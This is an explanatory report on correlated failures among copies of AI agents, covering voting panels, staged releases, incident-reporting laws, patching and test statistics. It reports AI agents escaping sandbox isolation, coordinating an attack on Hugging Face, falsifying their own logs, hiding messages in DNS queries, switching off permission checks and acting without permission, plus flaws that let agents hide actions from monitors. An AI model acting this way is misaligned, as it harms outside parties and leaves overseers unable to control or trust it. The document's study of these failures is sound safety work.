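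Restoring the whole database also discards more orders the longer the shop waits. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour, going back to a copy from just before the change discards 200 orders after an hour and 4,800 after a day. An engineer can avoid this by loading the backup into a separate database and copying back only the old discount. This works well for one value if she knows which one the agent changed, but much less well for the 4,000 customer records that the shop's agent merged, because customers will have placed new orders under the merged records and someone has to work out which customer placed each one.

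Backups also expire. If the shop keeps daily backups for 30 days, then a month after the agent's change, every remaining copy contains the wrong discount. Logs expire too, and without them the engineer may not be able to find out what else the agent changed. If the agent corrupts the accountants' quarterly archive, the last good copy may be gone before they next open it. Keeping one backup from each month for a year would preserve a good copy, but the shop would have to store twelve more backups.

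## What changes when many copies run the same model?

Suppose 1,000 shops each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy does one task a day with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the copies fail independently, about one task fails each day. The developer is almost certain to see a failure within a week, and can study it and fix the fault after only a few tasks have failed.

Now suppose the copies fail only when something affects them all at once, such as a change in how the cloud provider names its databases, and that this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day. Nothing goes wrong for about 1,000 days on average, and then all 1,000 tasks fail on the same day. The average is still one failure a day, so the total expected harm is the same. But a developer who watches these agents for a year has a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

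When several components fail because of one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Copies of one agent product are prone to it because they share the model and most of the prompt by design.

### How much 1,000 copies can tell

Most groups of copies fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation r between two copies is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each copy fails on 1 day in 1,000 and r is 0.1, a copy has about a 10% chance of failing on a day when another copy does, which is about 100 times its usual rate.

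Correlation reduces how much developers can learn from watching many copies. The effective sample size of n copies is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective sample size from the variance of an average. When n independent copies each fail with probability p, the variance of their average failure rate is p × (1 − p) / n. If the failures of every pair of copies have correlation r, the added covariances multiply that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective sample size is the number of independent copies whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated copies, which is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

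If the outcomes of any two copies have correlation r, then n copies give an effective sample size of n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, that is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. A million copies would also give about 10, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. If each of the 1,000 copies does one run a day, a month without a failure is 30,000 successful runs, but it is only about as informative as 300 independent ones, even if each day is independent of the next.

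### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few customers and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. Australia's Gradient Institute recommends that organisations running several agents test them in a similar way, gradually increasing exposure to possible harm (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

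Releasing a new version in stages always limits the damage, because only the copies that have the new version can fail. Whether a stage reveals a fault depends on what triggers it. Suppose the developer starts with 10 shops for 30 days. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 26%, rising to 95% with 100 shops. If one event triggers all the failures, the chance is 3% whether the stage has 10 shops or 1,000, and only a longer stage would raise it.

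Some triggers affect only certain customers. The script that deleted 48,218 files did so because the developer's project contained a particular kind of Windows folder. If 1 shop in 100 has such folders, a rollout stage of 10 shops has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a stage of 100 has a 63% chance. Choosing shops with different operating systems, cloud providers and sizes can raise these chances. A company's own staff make a poor first stage, because their machines and habits are probably alike.

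### Different models, same wrong answers

If copies of one model share faults, the obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are by comparing the answers of pairs of models on questions both got wrong. It covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032.

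In the smaller group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In the larger group, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that pattern holds, mixing models will give less protection as the models improve.

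The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while r in the formula above measures how often they are wrong together. Both matter in a vote, because a wrong answer can win only if enough voters choose it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm uses a model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Each firm interviewed the same number of people in both cases, but with language models the rejections fell more often on the same applicants.

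### Voting

Voting can correct mistakes that vary from run to run. If the shop's agent picks the wrong database in one run out of 50, and three copies choose independently and follow the majority, they pick the wrong one about once in 850 votes. But if the model mixes up the two database names every time, all the copies make the same mistake, and adding more copies doesn't help.

Panels of different models do better than this worst case, but often no better than their best member. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families answer three sets of 1,000 questions about language and everyday reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) ran a similar test with 15 models.

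| Questions | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On Kohli's first set, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a developer shouldn't treat a unanimous answer as nearly certain.

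Some of this correlation may come from the questions. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so a model that departs from the majority isn't always mistaken. But on the legal questions, which have official answers, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Panels are still useful because a developer often doesn't know in advance which model is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 between members from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another model helped more than adding another prompt.

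### Measured and modelled correlation

The figures from Kim and colleagues, Kohli and *SynthAVE* are measurements. Other claims about correlated failure are less reliable because they come from a formula or simulation that assumes how the failures are related.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective sample size doesn't determine how well a vote works. For example, 1,001 voters who are each right 70% of the time can have a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.1 in different ways. If they all give one shared answer on a random tenth of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 97% of the time. If instead a fifth of the questions are misleading, and each voter is right 41% of the time on those and 77% on the others, the majority gets nearly every misleading question wrong and is right only 80% of the time.

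Statistical models fitted to measured correlations can also underestimate how often all the language models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 language models in its collection failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used their average correlation predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

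It is also easy to overestimate r. Accurate judges all accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so their verdicts look highly correlated even if their errors are unrelated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates correlation separately for right and wrong answers.

None of these measurements covers rare, destructive actions by agents. An r measured on questions that models get wrong a third of the time may not apply to a deletion that goes wrong once in 10,000 runs.

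### One copy checking another

Many developers have one agent review another's work, often using the same model with a different prompt. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong deletion in 1 task out of 100. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's and it approves 5% of wrong deletions, 1 task in 2,000 ends in a wrong deletion. If the reviewer shares 90% of the agent's mistakes, and so approves 90% of the wrong deletions, the rate is 1 in 111.

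Copies of the same model can fail on mostly the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another and a program scored both against fixed rules. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The model failed about 38% of tasks. If the two agents' failures were independent, both would fail on about 14% of all tasks, but with a 90% overlap both fail on about 36%.

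Some of this overlap comes from the handoff, because the second agent starts from the first one's bad output. But the overlap was also 83–85% between two copies in an arrangement where two of three workers had to succeed. Changing the model for one of the two agents reduced the association between their failures in all six comparisons. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that choosing the new model from a different company would help more than choosing one from the same company, but they found no reliable difference.

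Most of the models were small, but in a further test the first agent ran the much stronger Grok 4.5 and failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent, which still used the Mistral model, failed the same 33. Its overall failure rate was much lower, at about 6% compared with 37%, so it benefited from good input but corrected none of the first agent's failures.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when one model grades another. The grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer would have been wrong.

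### Different reviewers, same evidence

Reviewers that run different models can still fail together if they read the same faulty information. For a panel that approves a change when enough members agree, He and Yu count the fewest separate faults that could affect enough members to approve it (*The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, 2026). If three of five members must agree and three read the same out-of-date monitoring data, that single fault could be enough, whichever models they run.

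Suppose the online shop has three reviewers and requires two approvals before a deletion. If all three look up the database in the configuration file that misled the agent, one misleading line is enough to get the deletion approved. If one reads the file, another counts the orders received in the past hour, and the third lists the programs connected to the database, two of these sources would have to be misleading. Using different sources helps even if the reviewers are copies of one model, though a fault in the model would still affect all three.

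He and Yu also prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can't make the panel more resistant to shared faults. If three approvals are enough, a fault needs to reach only three reviewers, whether the panel has five members or 50.

These results come from proofs and simulations. They include only the faults that someone listed, so finding another shared source of faults can only lower the number. He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing the idea with real models.

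An earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), reports a test of such a panel on 500 scenarios. A single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while a panel with different models, different roles and vetoes approved 0.3%, a much larger gain than the voting results suggest. But He and Yu wrote the scenarios themselves and left ambiguous ones out of the safety results, and reviewers may be most likely to share a misreading in those cases.

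### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, but they shared one service, which supplied software packages.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through that service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They reached its live servers, private data and source code by using login credentials that people had exposed online and exploiting flaws in its systems, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*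 (2026).

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents that joined tasks that nobody could complete, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They found one within hours but didn't use it because they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents shared the belief, so most of the later effort, including the attack that caused damage at another company, went into getting around the supposed check or learning how the scoring worked.

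The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. Staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the attack began.

Agents in training had already left notes for one another through the same service in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents that were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

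Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several signals. OpenAI says leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The failure first appeared in a milder form, as defenders of correction after deployment expect. People saw it but did not treat it as a sign of something worse.

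Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They could publish only what OpenAI agreed to release. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, so the logs are not entirely trustworthy either. The incident also involved unusual models. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

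### When copies communicate

Copies that share a fault but do not influence each other fail separately. Each one fails only if it meets the trigger itself, and the total harm is the sum of what each does alone. Cutting the connections between copies would not help, because the failures do not depend on them. Each failed copy's transcript shows the whole failure, so a developer can learn the cause from one transcript.

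When copies can communicate, a discovery by one can reach others that would not have made it themselves. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. About two get out on average if the agents are isolated, but if they can leave messages for one another, one that escapes can tell the others how, and every agent that reads the message can get out too. Tests of single agents would probably miss this risk.

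Agents that communicate can also divide up the work. In the OpenAI tests, one agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. METR concluded that together they achieved results none could have achieved alone. A developer who read only one agent's transcript would have seen only part of a plan that began with other agents.

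Isolation helps, but it has to cover every service the agents share. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but had to give the agents some way to install software.

Communication can also make a group of agents more reliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite tests, covering 29,000 runs, that introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3%, because the correct information could reach a flat team by another route. But 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Agents that see one another's answers may also repeat them instead of checking them, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias.

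### One fix for every copy

Shared weights make failures more widespread, but they also make them easier to correct. When a developer trains a model to check a database before deleting it, every copy receives that training with the next release, whereas an engineer who learns to do the same still has to teach her colleagues. If a thousand companies had each built a different agent, they might have a thousand different faults to find and fix.

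A fix or shutdown reaches every copy of a model only if the developer knows where all the copies are. By July 23, three days after linking its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On July 25 it stopped training and running the model responsible and models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family still in use. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

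Material that agents leave behind can also outlast them. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain control of the service. Withdrawing the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

Training can spread bad habits as well as lessons to every copy. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board. When OpenAI closed the old routes and resumed the tests with the same model, agents running it found a new way to leave messages.

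Using several models limits how much one fault can break at once, but each model needs its own tests and fixes. The benefit depends on how differently the models fail. The developer has to measure this, because coming from different companies is not good evidence that models fail differently.

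## How does a reported failure become a fix that holds?

After the agent deletes the customers' orders, the shop's engineer writes to the company that makes the agent. Her message will protect other shops only if it reaches somebody who can change the agent and the change works in situations the developers haven't seen. It could easily get no further than the support desk, as happened with a customer's warning to Railway before the PocketOS deletion.

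### Incidents that companies must report

Under three recent laws, AI companies must report some failures to a government.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Few systems to apply to before December 2027 |
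| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

In the EU, "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that maintains a shop's servers probably isn't covered. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a reported incident and take corrective action, but it may not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A quick patch can destroy evidence, so even developers these rules don't cover would do well to save the faulty version and its logs first.

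The EU AI Act gives developers a small incentive to patch old agents lightly, because a thorough repair could bring an agent under the Act's high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), if a system for one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk is already on the market when the rules for those uses start, it comes under them only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products (Holistic AI, *Article 113*).

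California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's deadline is shorter, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines there go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

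Both states define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from an injury to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

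OpenAI arguably had no duty under California's AI law to report even the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not trying to provoke deception. They think the law's requirement of a higher risk of catastrophe is harder to meet, since the attack injured nobody and cost little. Their reading fits the wording of the law better. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

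These deadlines do little to speed up the discovery of incidents, because they start when a company learns of one. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that its agent had opened Medicare files, and even New York's 72-hour deadline would have started only then. Companies can find incidents sooner by searching their own records. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

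The required reports also contain too little information to fix anything. California requires a developer to give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also ask what the model's instructions and incentives were, how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before. The shop's engineer should send the agent's developer similar detail: the whole trajectory, the versions of the model and harness, and a list of what the agent's login could do.

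### Five places to patch

Suppose the developers receive the report and trace the failure to the step where the agent matched a name to the wrong database. They can change the instructions, the harness, the permissions or the model's training, or they can withdraw the model. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from when the developers know the cause.

| Where to patch | Time to reach users | How far the fix extends | What it may break |
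|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Hours to days | Cases where the model remembers the rule and sees that it applies | Work that another rule governs |
| Harness | Days | Every call that the check recognises | Legitimate jobs that look like the bad one |
| Permissions | Minutes for one customer, much longer for all | Every action that needs the permission | Jobs that need the same permission |
| Training data | Days to weeks | Possibly to situations that nobody listed | Skills that nobody tested |
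| Withdrawal | Seconds to hours, if the developer hosts the model | Everything the model does | All work that depends on the model |

An instruction to check a database's recent activity before deleting it could go out the day the failure is reported, but the agent might no longer follow it after forty steps. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A new rule can also do harm elsewhere, so it needs the same tests as a larger change. Anthropic's 25-word limit, for example, lowered the quality of Claude Code's work.

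A check in the harness could count the orders in the past hour and hold the deletion if there were any. This would work for every shop whose database the harness can read. It would miss an agent that deletes the whole server instead, and it would annoy a shop that means to delete a busy database.

Customers set the agent's permissions, so its developer can only offer safer defaults and warnings. A cloud provider is in a better position because it can change the rules for all its customers at once, as Railway did with its 48-hour wait.

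Training might make the model less confident when it matches names to databases, and so prevent mistakes in emails and invoices as well as deletions. It is the only one of the five options that could improve the agent's judgement, but it is the hardest to check, because the developers have to look for side effects in everything the model does. They would probably do best to add a check to the harness at once, keep it there while they train the model, and remove it only if the new model does well without it.

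### OpenAI's pause, four safeguards and a replay

In mid-2026 OpenAI used several of these patches on the model that had escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. It had disguised the login credential from a scanner as part of an attempt to take other systems' private solutions from the scoring service.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and made four additions before restoring limited access.

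- It built new tests from the observed failures, with the length and conditions of real runs in mind. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, which kept it within them for longer.
- It added the monitor that reads whole runs. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm.
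- It made it easier for users to inspect long runs, including the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It published three of the cases that the new safeguards missed, and judged all three to be of low severity. In one, the model started a copy of Codex with the permission checks off, though it could have done the job with them on. In another, it noticed that a machine had disappeared, logged in to other machines belonging to its user, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some belonging to other employees.

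In the third case, the model's commands were hanging, so it sent a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. By luck, the command timed out before it ran and did no harm. A developer who grades such cases by outcome will underrate what the monitor missed.

OpenAI gave no counts for the replays, so outsiders can't work out how much the safeguards improved. It also warned that a replayed model may not repeat its misbehaviour, because its output varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. An unfixed model that misbehaves in 30% of replays still has a 17% chance of getting through five without misbehaving. It takes nine clean replays to bring that chance below 5%.

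When OpenAI published its account on July 20, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. That same day, its staff linked other agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which KQED describes as a separate incident. A fix can hold where developers installed it while a similar failure appears in a part of the company that doesn't have the fix.

### Automating the search for a training fix

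Retraining a model is slow partly because people have to think of a method, try it and look for side effects. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that did this with little human help for problems such as political bias. In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures:

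- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (following instructions planted in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty.

Each failure was studied in a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) that often showed it. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle.

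1. An agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests, and all five agents see the result.

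The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, so a method that closes half of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero. An ordinary average would give it one third. The agents therefore had to find methods that helped on every test to score above zero.

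Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the fixes worked beyond the tests the agents had seen. First, they hid one test per failure from the agents. For prompt injection, the hidden test involved tool use, while the visible tests did not. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Second, they used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods and tried the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains held. Third, they ran Petri, a program in which one model invents new situations and talks to another over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest check because nobody had used it to choose the methods.

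When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. So a developer who turns the shop's report into a single test and trains the model until it passes should expect a narrow fix. The developer could instead write several tests from the same incident, varying the kind of database, the wording and the action that depends on matching a name.

The fixes probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't, even though some of the comparisons share a baseline.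 This matters for agents because a shop would gain little from one that lies less but more often ignores instructions such as "leave the live database alone".

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' 85% was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

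The agents were also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. A developer under pressure can do the same by retesting a patch until it passes. If a useless patch has a 5% chance of passing each time, 20 runs give a 64% chance of at least one pass.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was also the test the agent was optimising, so this result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in new situations. Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of their fixes survive extensive later training. Their method also needs a test that reveals the failure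 quickly, and they note that harder failures may appear only in tasks that last days.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Once developers have a patch, they can run the agent many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of runs, independently. The chance that n runs all go well is

(1 − p)^n.

If this chance is below 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so the developers can rule out that p with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest rate that fits a clean test is about

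3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, an agent's failure rate could still be 1% after 300 clean runs. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the developers need about 300,000 clean runs. If each run takes an hour, that is 34 years of agent time, or 12.5 days with 1,000 agents running at once.

A single failure makes the test longer.

| Failures seen | Highest rate that fits | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
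|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 780,000 |

Developers should set the number of runs in advance, because anyone who keeps extending a test until the results look good will eventually pass a bad patch. Good patches also often fail the test. A patch with a true failure rate of 1 in 300,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 1 in a million has a 74% chance.

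The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the developers write 3,000 tasks and run each 100 times. If the agent always fails on certain tasks and never on others, the repeats add no information, and 300,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Copies of one model tend to fail together, which also reduces the effective sample size.

Developers need far fewer test runs if they know what triggers the failure. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves two databases with similar names. If the agent deletes the wrong one in fewer than 1% of those runs, this fault causes fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 runs overall. Showing a rate below 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, all involving similarly named databases. OpenAI's tests built from incidents are useful for the same reason. This approach depends on correctly estimating how often the trigger occurs, and the result covers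 only this fault.

Real use supplies many runs cheaply, but it puts customers at risk. An agent with 100,000 runs a day reaches 300,000 in three days, and if the patch fails in 1 run in 10,000, about 30 customers will have been harmed by then. A first release limited to 1,000 runs a day would harm fewer customers each day, but would take 300 days to reach 300,000 runs.

### Runs that end too soon

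A test run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm before the test ended. If the agent deletes an archive that a shop's accountants open every 90 days, and the developers watch each test shop for a week, they will notice about 8% of such deletions. Their 300,000 runs with no reported harm are therefore equivalent to about 23,000 runs in which a deletion would have been noticed, and the agent could still be deleting the archive in 1 of every 7,800 runs.

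Looking for damage directly is usually better than waiting 90 days after each run for it to appear, which would delay every patch by three months. In a sandbox, developers can copy every file and database before the run, compare the copies with what is there afterwards, and find a missing archive the same day. They still have to decide which differences are wrong, and that is hard when the job involves changing 4,000 customer records. They also can't use a comparison to detect an agent reading private files, because reading doesn't change them, so they need a log of what the agent opened.

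### Holding a model back

When developers can't show that a patch works, they can stop training the model, stop using it or not release it. OpenAI did all of these in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company slowed its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). On August 28, OpenAI started the large training run it had been holding back, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

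In September another model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. It hid its messages in DNS queries, the requests that computers send to look up web addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitoring model caught it. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

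One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its maintainers corrected the code in February, before anyone knew the error was a security risk, but did not release a new version at the time. Systems running the released version therefore stayed vulnerable for months after the correction. The maintainers have since released corrected versions.

METR and Redwood Research also reported flaws from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. As of October 22, METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

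OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central switch for its research models. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing a response. After a decision to stop a job, the model stops responding within 35 seconds. The models also stop if Control Room fails, at least in frontier research, where this rule began. This is very fast by most standards, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has noticed the problem.

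Holding back a release disrupts customers less than withdrawing a model they already use. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks alone, but was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services when that could be unsafe. Both faults would make an agent's failures harder to correct, the first by hiding them and the second by causing more of them. Testing caught both faults before any customer had the model.

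OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model's efficiency and its work on slides and spreadsheets, but gives no figures for honesty or for staying within scope. Seven weeks is enough time to retrain a model and test it at length, but not to learn much about harm that takes a quarter to appear.

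In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had also delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen safety. Staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones and might never reach the public. Neither company announced a general halt. Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, and the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model, supports that.

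Outsiders have begun to check some of these safeguards. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether the monitors would notice if they did. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but objected that they will have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
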